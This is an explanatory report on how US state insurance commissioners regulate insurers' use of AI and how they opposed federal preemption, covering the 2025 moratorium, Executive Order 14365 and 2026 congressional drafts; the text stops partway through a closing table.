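# US insurance commissioners' opposition to federal preemption of state AI rules

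## How do US states regulate insurers' use of AI?

In the United States, the states do most insurance regulation, rather than the federal government. Each state has an insurance department headed by an official who, in most states, is called the insurance commissioner. The commissioner licenses insurers, reviews their rates, examines their finances and treatment of customers, and enforces the state's insurance laws. In 2025 the commissioners wrote twice to Congress to oppose proposals that would have halted state regulation of artificial intelligence. By then, more than half of the states had told insurers in writing how insurance law applies to AI.

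The commissioners wrote through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a standard-setting body run by the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC collects data and coordinates oversight between states, but it cannot legislate. It drafts model laws, which bind insurers only in states whose legislatures enact them, and model bulletins, which are template notices from a commissioner to insurers and have effect only where a state issues them.

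Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state rules by replacing them with a federal standard, or by forbidding states to enforce them without setting a federal standard. State insurance rules have some protection because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation to the states unless Congress legislates specifically on insurance.

### Where insurers use AI

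Between 2021 and 2025 the NAIC surveyed insurers in four lines of business. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, set the results side by side:

| Line of insurance | Survey year | States surveying | Insurers answering | Using, planning or exploring AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | 2021 | 9 | 193 | 169 (88%) |
| Homeowners | 2023 | 10 | 194 | 136 (70%) |
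| Life | 2023 | 14 | 161 | 94 (58%) |
| Health | 2025 | 16 | 93 | 78 (84%) |

The last column overstates actual use at the time because it includes companies that were only researching or prototyping a system. The surveys mostly covered larger insurers (for auto, those writing more than $75 million in premiums). The auto figure is five years old and predates the spread of generative AI, so it is a poor guide to what auto insurers do today.

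Claims handling is a leading use. 80% of auto insurers used AI for it or were considering doing so, compared with 60% of homeowners insurers and 54% of health insurers. The systems help adjusters look up information, estimate settlements and assess photographs of damage. Between 55% and 65% of insurers in the same three lines reported AI for fraud detection, mostly to pick out claims for a human investigator. Pricing is a less common use, with 40% of auto insurers and 46% of homeowners insurers reporting that they used AI to set rates or were working on it. The published figures for life insurers are inconsistent, because they show 128 companies using or planning to use AI for marketing but only 94 reporting any use or plans.

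The harms that commissioners worry about from these systems are already the subject of lawsuits. Cole and colleagues describe a class action against State Farm alleging that algorithmic tools for screening claims led to worse treatment of Black policyholders, and a suit against the health insurer Cigna over an algorithm that allegedly rejected claims without a physician's review.

### What the model bulletin requires

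The NAIC began by adopting principles in 2020 that call for AI to be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent, and secure and robust. These were too general to guide an insurer's daily work. In 2023, a committee of regulators from 15 states drafted more specific guidance and put it through two rounds of public comment. The full membership adopted it that December as the Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers.

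Announcing the vote, the NAIC (2023) described the bulletin as "not a model law or regulation" but a guiding document meant to make regulators' expectations more uniform. A commissioner can issue a bulletin without waiting for a legislature, but can use it only to explain and apply duties that the law already contains.

Those duties come from five older model laws, which the states have enacted in their own versions. The NAIC (2023) lists them at the start of the bulletin:

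- a law against unfair trade practices;
- a law on the fair settlement of claims;
- a law requiring insurers to report each year on their corporate governance;
- a rating law, under which property and casualty rates must not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory";
- a law on market conduct, which lets the department investigate how an insurer treats its customers.

In insurance law, unfair discrimination means treating people of similar risk differently without a justification that the law accepts. Insurers can charge a driver with three crashes more than a driver with none because the two pose different risks.

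Suppose an auto insurer buys a model from a vendor. The model estimates the chance of a crash from facts about the driver and the car, and the insurer uses that estimate to set a premium. The rating law applies to this premium exactly as it would to one an actuary calculated by hand, so the insurer cannot defend an unfair rate by blaming the software.

The model also falls within the bulletin's definition of an "AI System," a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates predictions, recommendations, content or other output influencing decisions. The definition is broad enough to cover customer-service chatbots and fraud scores as well.

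Every insurer with an AI System that makes or supports regulated decisions should have a written program for its responsible use, called the AIS Program. The program is meant to reduce the risk of an "Adverse Consumer Outcome", which is a decision that both harms a consumer and violates the insurance standards the department enforces. A high premium justified by the driver's risk is therefore not an Adverse Consumer Outcome.

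For the pricing model, the program would work roughly as follows.

**Governance.** Senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees are responsible for the program. The insurer decides who may approve the model, who checks it independently and who is told about problems. It can use existing committees and borrow from an outside standard, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

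**Risk controls and testing.** The insurer keeps an inventory of its predictive models and documents how it developed and uses each one. It records where the driver data came from and checks the data for quality and bias. It then validates the model, for example by comparing its accuracy on data held back during development with its accuracy once it is used to quote real customers. It should also watch for model drift, a decline in performance as conditions diverge from those in the training data. For example, a crash model trained on one period's traffic can become less accurate as traffic patterns change.

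An insurer remains responsible for a model it buys from a vendor. It should investigate the vendor and, "where appropriate and available", write contract terms that give it audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The qualification matters because a small insurer may have little bargaining power with a large data company. In the NAIC surveys, about 16% of homeowners insurers and 12% of health insurers said they used third-party data or models under contracts that limited what regulators could see.

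**Consumer notice.** The program should include a way to tell affected customers that AI is in use and to give them "appropriate levels of information" for the stage they are at, whether getting a quote or making a claim.

Insurers must have stronger controls where their use of AI could do more harm to consumers. Each insurer assesses the risk itself, considering the type of decision, how severe the harm could be, how involved humans are in the final decision, how explainable the result is, and how much it relies on third parties. A model that sets premiums for every customer needs stronger controls than one that drafts marketing emails.

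The last part of the bulletin covers market conduct examinations, in which a regulator inspects how an insurer treats customers. The department may ask for the AIS Program itself, the model inventory, the results of validation and drift tests, the vendor contract and the insurer's checks on the vendor. It may also ask about the pricing model specifically, whether or not the insurer has written a program. The bulletin ends by stating that insurers may show they comply with the law by other means and that it does not aim to prescribe particular practices or documents. On that wording, an insurer without an AIS Program has not broken a new rule, though it will have more difficulty in an examination. An insurer whose pricing model produces unfairly discriminatory rates has violated law that predates the bulletin.

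### Which states have adopted it

The NAIC (2026) list, updated on 1 May 2026, shows 24 states and the District of Columbia as adopters. Twenty-one of the 25 adopted in 2024 and four in 2025, the last being Hawaii in December. None joined in the first four months of 2026. Much of the South is missing from the list, including Florida, Georgia, Alabama and Tennessee. North Dakota and Utah, the home states of two of the NAIC officers who signed the 2025 letters to Congress, are also missing.

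The list also includes California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which have their own insurance-specific rules or guidance. Texas issued its bulletin in 2020 and California issued its in 2022, both before the NAIC's.

Colorado's approach is the most demanding of the four in form because it is a binding regulation. Regulation 10-1-1 took effect in November 2023 and at first applied only to life insurers. It covers outside consumer data that insurers use to supplement or replace traditional factors in deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms, along with the algorithms and predictive models that use such data. As Cole and colleagues describe it, an insurer must have a framework for determining whether these tools result in unfair discrimination by race, and must remedy any that it finds. The board or a board committee oversees the work, and the insurer is responsible for its vendors.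 Since October 2025, an amended version has also covered auto and health insurers. An insurer using the pricing model in the example above would therefore have a specific legal duty in Colorado to determine whether it unfairly discriminates by race, whereas the model bulletin only encourages testing for bias in general terms.

State legislatures have also acted on single issues. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, whatever an insurer's AI system recommends. In November 2026, California's insurance department began asking insurers for information on their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

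### Is the bulletin too vague?

Cole and colleagues, writing in the NAIC's own journal, make the most developed criticism of the bulletin's content. They approve of the bulletin overall but find that it gives insurers few measurable standards. It sets no testing frequency for models and no baseline for fairness, accuracy or drift. In the pricing example, the insurer should look for unfair discrimination, but the bulletin does not specify how large a difference between groups of drivers should prompt action. Two insurers could test the same model quite differently and each believe it had done enough.

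They also find the consumer provisions thin. An insurer should tell customers that it uses AI, but the bulletin doesn't suggest wording, explain how to notify someone of an adverse decision made with AI, or describe what should happen next. It also gives the driver with the surprising premium no new right to an explanation, a human review or an appeal, and it could hardly create one, since it only interprets existing statutes.

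Regulators designed the bulletin to keep controls in proportion to harm, and during drafting they shifted its focus toward outcomes in response to public comments. A fixed testing schedule would treat an insurer with one simple model like an insurer with hundreds. Consumers also keep every protection in the older statutes, which apply regardless of the method an insurer uses. This is a reasonable defense of leaving the methods open, but a weaker defense of omitting benchmarks. Examiners have to decide whether a pricing model is unfairly discriminatory, and without a shared benchmark, examiners in two states may well decide differently. As a compromise, Cole and colleagues propose that the NAIC recommend, but not require, testing frequencies and baselines, and that it add a short AI section to the annual statements insurers already file.

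### The evaluation tool

Since 2025, the commissioners have focused on a standard set of questions for examiners. They first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 2026 (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). Its use is optional. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, presented it as a way "to better understand what it is that companies are doing" (Hilton, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, 2025). In *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, Hilton reported heavy criticism from insurers' trade groups as the regulators settled on a trial with ten companies.

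Twelve states began the pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida and Louisiana took part although neither had adopted the model bulletin. Some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to August papers from the working group in charge (NAIC, 2026).

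The draft in those papers has four parts. In the first, the insurer counts its AI systems in each area of business, with separate counts for models that directly affect consumers and those that could materially affect its finances. If the answers show little or low-risk use, the examiner can stop there. Otherwise, the examiner can ask about the AIS Program, the high-risk models and the data behind them. An insurer that has already given the information to another state can say so, and the examiner may accept the earlier answer if it is still current. This instruction is relevant to the complaint that state regulation multiplies paperwork.

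By July the pilot had shown regulators that they needed tighter definitions, a clearer test of which uses were "material" and more precise requests for information, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). They also had to decide how to treat generalized linear models, statistical formulas that can, for instance, relate a driver's age to the probability of an accident. Many people would not call these formulas AI. The August draft classes them as machine learning, warns that they too can cause unfair discrimination, and counts them in a separate column. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* treated this as a widening of the pilot. The staff summary in the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* gives more weight to the possibility that an examiner who sees that an insurer uses only one type of model could limit further questions.

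If the pricing model in the example is one of these formulas, the insurer would now report it under ratemaking as a model with direct consumer impact. The examiner could then ask how the insurer tested it and who checked the tests. The Supplement makes examinations more alike, but it sets no minimum standard for fairness or accuracy, and its drafters note that the questions about AIS Programs create no new requirements for those programs.

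Asking insurers for their model inventories and test results may at least show whether they follow their written AI programs. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group that two companies can have the same AI policy but govern AI very differently in practice. The answer Imsirovic heard most consistently from insurers was that a human is "in the loop", usually given in conversation and with little documentation. This is only an impression, because AM Best does not collect the information systematically. Still, regulators could use the inventories and test results to challenge such an answer.

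The regulators aimed to adopt a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting, where the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* had a session on 16 November 2026. It is unclear whether they did. On the same day, another working group released a revised draft framework for vendors that supply data and models for property and casualty pricing and underwriting, with comments open until 30 December, according to the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*. The model bulletin affects these vendors only through their contracts with insurers.

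## What did the insurance commissioners tell Congress in 2025?

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The vote was 215 to 214, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most AI rules. The insurance commissioners objected within two weeks, and objected again in stronger terms when the idea came back in the autumn.

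### What the House passed

The moratorium, as the U.S. Congress published it, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

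The House took its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. An AI system was any tool that runs wholly or partly on such technology. The third term reached further. An automated decision system was any computational process that

- derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI;
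- produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation;
- does so "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

Paragraph (2) held the exceptions. States could have gone on enforcing any provision that carries a criminal penalty. They could also have enforced a law that met these conditions:

- (i) its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing in a way that helps people adopt it;
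- (ii) it places no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design, documentation or liability rule, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a general law imposes it equally on non-AI systems that do a comparable job;
- (iii) it charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. An ordinary consumer protection law would have failed at (i) because its purpose is not to promote AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, read the list more generously at the time. It treated the conditions as separate exceptions, under which general laws could still apply to AI. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* took a similar view of the committee's draft.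 But if meeting any one condition were enough, (iii) would exempt every law that charges no fee, and the moratorium would ban very little.

The drafters probably meant the fee condition to apply both to laws that promote AI and to generally applicable laws. Arnold and Bullock (2025) noted in *The AI Moratorium* that a later Senate draft rearranged the paragraphs to have that effect. On that reading, either kind of law could be exempt from the moratorium, but only if it met the fee condition.

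### The case for a moratorium

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made the main business argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 9 June, which five other national associations and scores of state and local chambers also signed. The signatories counted more than 1,000 AI-related state and local bills introduced that year, and warned of a "growing patchwork" that would limit the development and use of AI. They argued that because companies prefer to sell one national product, a strict state's rules also affect customers in states that have chosen not to regulate. A ten-year moratorium on state rules, they said, would give Congress time to write national ones where it saw a need.

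The point about national products is strong, because a state's voters have no say over another state's rules. The figures are weaker evidence. Legislatures reject most bills, so a count of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of the law companies face. The signers also cited a Chamber report in which 25% of small business owners said they were not using AI because of legal or compliance concerns, but that figure does not separate state AI laws from other legal worries.

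IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* quotes other supporters of a moratorium, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who argued that conflicting state rules would weaken the United States in its competition with China. The same article reports that Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported a moratorium, although Colorado has the most demanding insurance rule on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Association, an AI industry group, backed the moratorium as a step toward one set of federal rules and also asked Congress to extend it to state privacy laws.

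### The June letter

The commissioners wrote to the Senate's two party leaders and to the chairman and senior Democrat of its Commerce Committee. The letter is dated 4 June 2025, according to the Captive.com article *NAIC Opposes Federal Moratorium on AI Regulation in Insurance Sector* (2025). The NAIC's four elected officers and its chief executive, Gary Anderson, signed the letter.

The NAIC first objected to the definitions, arguing that they could cover calculations, simulations and forecasts in "millions if not hundreds of millions of Excel spreadsheets", along with databases and scripts that insurers use for rates, underwriting and claims. It said regulators might then be unable to respond to new risks even where no real AI was involved. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) supports the general point, concluding that the definition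 of automated decision systems would probably affect oversight of insurance and other sectors.

States already review rates and models to check that premiums are neither excessive nor inadequate and that insurers do not discriminate unfairly. The officers wrote that a moratorium could disrupt those reviews and keep regulators from adapting them just as predictive analytics was spreading.

They also argued that a moratorium would create uncertainty, and that insurers might delay investments while they waited for courts to decide which rules still applied. The officers gave no example or estimate of such a delay. They expected litigation because, as a footnote explained, the McCarran-Ferguson Act might protect state insurance laws from the moratorium altogether. This weakens their warning about lost oversight, since regulators would keep their powers if the Act did protect those laws, and the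 harm would be a period of uncertainty. The Chamber also appealed to certainty but reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that differing state rules made companies hesitate.

Finally, the officers said that states were already acting together. They described the model bulletin as "requiring" insurers to have written AI governance programs, but the word in the bulletin is "expected". The stronger verb makes it look as though a moratorium would have overridden a binding national rule rather than guidance.

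The officers asked the Senate to reject the moratorium or, failing that, to "explicitly carve out", or exempt, state regulation of AI in the business of insurance. The legal blog InsureReinsure reported the opposite of the second request, saying that the NAIC wanted the Senate to reject a carve-out as well.

### Testing the definitions on a driver score

Suppose the auto insurer's pricing model from the earlier example is a statistical formula that scores each driver's crash risk, and the insurer files rates based on that score with the state insurance department. The formula is an automated decision system under the bill because it derives from statistical modeling, produces a score and largely determines what each driver pays. If the vendor sells the formula to insurers in several states, the formula has also entered interstate commerce.

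The commissioners were right about ordinary statistics, but their argument about spreadsheets was weaker. A spreadsheet that adds up last year's claims probably falls outside the definition because it produces no score or recommendation, though one that ranks claims for investigation is probably covered.

What the department could still do about the driver score depends on how a court read the exceptions:

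| State power | If a law must meet every condition | If a general law has its own route |
|---|---|---|
| Rating law against excessive or unfairly discriminatory rates | Not saved | Saved, because it applies however the insurer calculates the rate |
| Colorado's duty to check algorithms for unfair discrimination by race | Not saved | Probably not saved, because it singles out algorithms, predictive models and the data they use |
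| Demands for AI inventories, validation results and drift tests | Not saved | Doubtful, because these are documentation requirements for AI |
| Provisions that carry a criminal penalty | Saved | Saved |

Even on the literal reading, a court could still hold that the rating law needs no exception because a law about prices does not regulate AI. The R Street Institute thought courts might well read the ban narrowly. A March 2026 NAIC brief supports this argument by stating that existing insurance laws apply whether a human, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision. The exception for general laws would protect laws of that kind.

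The department would therefore probably have kept its power to reject an unfair rate but lost some of its ways to detect one. An examiner who cannot require an insurer to show how it tested its formula has to judge the formula by its results. In this example, the warning about model review was sound for AI-specific rules but overstated for general rate standards.

The NAIC's own bulletin also defines "AI System" broadly, which leaves its criticism of the moratorium's definition open to challenge. But the bulletin scales controls to possible harm, so an insurer has to do little more for a trivial tool than list it in an inventory. The moratorium would have removed the protection of state AI rules for every tool within its definition, regardless of possible harm, whether the tool drafted emails or set drivers' premiums.

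### Do NAIC templates answer the patchwork complaint?

The commissioners responded to criticism that state rules were a patchwork by saying that states already coordinate. States share practices through the NAIC, and according to the June letter, "over half of all states" had adopted the bulletin or similar guidance, with more following. An insurer in several adopting states can, in principle, run one AI program for all of them.

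The adoption record partly supports this reply. "Over half" was accurate only because the officers counted states with similar guidance as well as those that had adopted the bulletin, and the bulletin's adoption list still had only 24 states in May 2026. Two states that adopt the bulletin could also judge the same driver score differently, because it doesn't set testing standards.

Rival templates that states could copy have appeared too. In July 2025, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025), the main trade groups for life, health, and property and casualty insurers, commented on a model act about insurers' AI from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state lawmakers. The model act followed a bill that had failed in Florida. The founders of the American InsurTech Council, a policy group for insurance technology, also sent NCOIL a draft act (Wieske, Friou and colleagues,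 2025).

Still, the moratorium in H.R. 1 would have done little to make insurance regulation more uniform. It would have stopped states from enforcing their AI rules without setting a federal standard for insurers' AI. Insurers would still have needed a license in each state and, for many lines of insurance, approval of their rates there. The patchwork argument is stronger for a software company that otherwise has no state regulator. For insurers, it better supports a single national standard than a moratorium.

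### Where the industry stood

Like the commissioners, the National Association of Professional Insurance Agents (PIA, 2025) asked Senate leaders, in a letter on 16 June, to drop the moratorium or exempt insurance. PIA stated that nearly 30 states had adopted the model bulletin, a figure that is too high unless it includes states with related rules. PIA's *Let States Regulate Artificial Intelligence* also repeated the NAIC's point about the definitions.

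In May, Scott Harrison, a founder of the American InsurTech Council, asked Congress to exempt insurance from the moratorium, PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported. Although new technology firms often complain about state rules, the council later said that it "strongly opposes" the measure, which it said would leave "a dangerous vacuum in oversight", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Rejects Proposed Moratorium on State Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025).

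That headline goes too far, because the article quotes agents, the InsurTech Council, regulators and state legislators, but no insurer. The four big insurer groups, which represent most of the US industry, seem to have stayed out of the public argument. When PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance trade groups evaluate Trump's tax bill* (2025) reported on the Senate bill, the mutual insurers' group NAMIC used its comment to praise a tax on investors who fund lawsuits. None of the national associations that signed the Chamber's letter represents insurers either. The four groups may have stayed quiet because they are satisfied with state regulation, because their members disagree, or because they don't want to offend either side, but the public record doesn't show which.

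### How the moratorium fell

On 5 June, a day after the commissioners' letter, Senate Republicans released a new version of the text it had criticized. This version made the ten-year moratorium a condition of money from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks, so a state could keep its AI rules by giving up the funds.

The change was a response to the Senate's budget rules. H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, which can pass with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions with no real bearing on the budget from such bills. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, explained that the moratorium could stay in the bill only if it was a necessary condition of federal spending. LawAI doubted that it met this test, partly because private parties seemed able to enforce it.

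On 29 June a further version cut the period to five years. It also tried to protect laws on child sexual abuse material and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, which mattered to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Under a new test, even a general law would lose its exemption if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock expected heavy litigation over those words, and thought that any company facing enforcement could probably sue. This was arguably worse for insurance than the House text, because an insurer whose rates a department had rejected could have claimed that the rating law unduly burdened its model.

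The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Center for American Progress, 2025), and President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July (McDermott Will & Emery, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). The Center, a progressive think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes its defeat to poor drafting and the awkward changes needed to satisfy the budget rules.

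That September the NAIC's four officers wrote in Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025) that their "swift action", including the letter, "helped defeat the AI moratorium". It probably did help a little, but many others objected too. Attorneys general from 40 states had objected in May. In early June, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state lawmakers and one independent signed a letter, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). NCOIL (2025) protested that constituents "cannot wait 10 years". State securities regulators made a similar case, and in *NASAA Continues to Caution Against Moratorium on Enforcing State Artificial Intelligence Laws* their president, Van Buskirk (2025), warned of more online investment scams.

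The late bargaining, which concerned children and recording artists, is better evidence of what moved senators. Arnold and Bullock list no exemption for insurance among the final changes. Because 99 senators voted the same way, it is also hard to credit any single group with the result. The officers themselves wrote that they had added their voices to a "mountain of concerns".

### The December letter

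The idea returned in November 2025, when Trump wrote on Truth Social that state overregulation threatened the economic growth AI investment was bringing. The NAIC (2025) sent its second letter on 4 December.

Much of the letter repeats the June text word for word, including the mention of spreadsheets and the claim that the bulletin "requires" AI programs. This time the officers wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House as well as the Senate, and no longer to the heads of the Commerce Committee. They had expressed "concerns" about one bill in June, but now declared "strong opposition" to any proposal for a broad federal moratorium on state authority over AI. They had no single text to criticize, so they pointed to the sweeping definitions in "prior drafts" and argued that any new version might repeat them.

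The commissioners also made their fallback request clearer, asking Congress to reject a moratorium "or, at minimum," carve out insurance. This wording can't be misread the way the June letter was. A week later, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

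## How have commissioners responded to federal moves since December 2025?

The NAIC objected to Executive Order 14365 five days after President Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, and argued against preemption again in March 2026. Debate then returned to Congress, where the proposals became narrower. Two proposals that House members published in the summer of 2026 would leave most state rules on insurers' AI in place. But Colorado's commissioner thinks guidance alone won't keep other regulators out of insurance, and wants the NAIC to write a model law on AI.

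### What the order set in motion

Trump's case for the order was that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. The goal was a "minimally burdensome national standard" from Congress. Until then, according to the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), federal officials had several jobs to do:

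- The Attorney General would set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would publish, within 90 days, a list of "onerous" state AI laws and of laws the task force should look at.
- Commerce would make states with onerous laws ineligible for some of the remaining money in BEAD, the broadband program that Senate Republicans had tried to use in a similar way in June 2025. Other agencies would consider whether they could put such conditions on their own grants.
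- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

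The order made exceptions only for the draft bill. The advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The last exception covered "other topics as shall be determined", so officials could have added insurance, which the order does not mention. That exception would have bound only the advisers, so the task force and the Commerce Department could still have targeted insurance rules.

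The order defines neither AI nor a state AI law, so its reach into insurance is unclear. Two passages might apply. One criticizes a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the theory that it may force AI models to give false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. An official who accepted that theory could also apply it to Colorado's separate insurance rule on racial discrimination. The other passage directs Commerce to identify laws that may compel "AI developers or deployers" to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. An insurer that prices policies with a model is a deployer, and examiners ask such insurers for inventories and test results, but this does not show that the requests are unconstitutional.

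The administration announced the task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce missed its 11 March deadline and had still not released its list by 27 March, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight noted in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The delay held up other parts of the order, because the communications commission's deadline runs from the list's publication and the broadband penalty depends on the list.

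### The NAIC's reply

*Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order* (16 December 2025) expressed "deep concern" that the order could affect routine analytical tools and keep regulators from dealing with risks in rates, underwriting and claims, "even when no true AI is involved".

Most of these objections came from the two letters to Congress and apply less well to the order. The letters criticized a bill's broad definitions, but the order contains no definitions. The moratorium would also have directly stopped states from enforcing their AI rules. The order instructed federal agencies, so a state insurance department could keep reviewing rates unless a court or Congress stopped it.

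The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. Colorado insurers and their regulator could not tell from the order whether the state's insurance regulation counted as onerous, and without the list they had to wait to find out.

The NAIC asked the administration to reconsider the order and, "at a minimum", to affirm state regulation of AI in the business of insurance. The latter request was modest, since officials could have met it without withdrawing the order. The NAIC also called for renewed collaboration between federal and state regulators. Oddly, its statement does not mention the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which the commissioners had cited in June as a possible defense against preemption.

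State legislators were blunter. Officers of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) said they were "greatly disturbed" and expected the administration to hear from the courts about a "questionable Order".

In January the commissioners backed the McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act, introduced by Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican. The bill would abolish the Federal Insurance Office, a Treasury office created in 2010, and give the state regulators' representative a vote on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where federal financial regulators monitor risks to the whole system. The NAIC welcomed the bill in *'McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act' Reaffirms State-Based Insurance Regulation* (2026) as restoring "the proper balance" between the states and the federal government. The release does not mention AI, and none of the changes it describes would protect state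 AI rules from preemption. The bill is part of an older debate over whether there should be a federal insurance office.

### The White House framework and the states' case

In March 2026, three NAIC staff members set out the association's position for policymakers in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026). They opposed any federal preemption that would undermine consumer protections or "the McCarran-Ferguson framework", and warned that a moratorium would leave gaps in regulation. They also described state supervision of insurers' AI as "highly coordinated and consistent". "Coordinated" is fair, but "consistent" is an overstatement, since about half the states had not adopted the model bulletin and the trial of common examination questions was only starting.

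The brief predates the White House's own proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which came out on 20 March. In four pages of nonbinding recommendations, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their police powers, their zoning authority and control over their own use of AI, according to Crossan and colleagues, but would have less room to regulate how companies develop AI models.

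Insurance regulation is a traditional use of the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. On a generous reading of the framework, then, commissioners would lose little. But Congress would have to decide what makes a burden undue, a problem that the last Senate version of the 2025 moratorium also raised. The framework also favors existing federal agencies over a new AI regulator, which fits insurance poorly because its existing regulators are mostly the states.

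Congress was already divided. Two days before the framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page draft that would constrain state AI regulation while placing new duties on developers. On the day of the framework, five House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order and block a moratorium.

The insurance legislators responded on 19 April with NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). They argue that states keep their authority under the McCarran-Ferguson Act because Congress has passed no law specifically about insurers' use of AI. The resolution, which has no legal force, encourages states to regulate by principles and to harmonize their rules while leaving room for local conditions.

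NCOIL chose to send copies to congressional leaders and to the banking and financial services committees, the usual audience for insurance policy. It did not name the commerce committees, which have handled much of the AI legislation.

### The June draft: building AI and using it

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its main safety duties fall on companies that train frontier models, which the draft defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Few if any insurers train such models. The law firm McGuireWoods concluded in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that those requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations.

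The preemption clause covers more models than the safety duties do. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", whatever the model's size. States would keep their general laws and any rules about what happens once a model is in use.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names the state laws the sponsors had in mind. They include a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, part of another California law on marking AI-generated content, and frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that the draft would turn into federal standards. None is an insurance law, and the preemption clause has no exemption for insurance. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no provision about insurers.

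Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended the draft in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. She argued that the United States should not regulate itself "into falling behind China" with fifty different state laws. That argument best supports preempting state rules on AI development, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It is weaker for rules on insurers' use of AI, as it was in 2025.

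For an insurer that buys its driver score from a vendor, the draft would change little. The insurer uses the model, and states could go on regulating that use. An insurer that trains its own score is in a less certain position. The draft counts anyone who sets a model's training objectives and then trains or fine-tunes it as a developer. Development covers everything up to deployment, including the decision about whether a model meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. On the draft's wording, a court might sort binding state requirements like this:

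| State requirement | Likely effect of the June draft |
|---|---|
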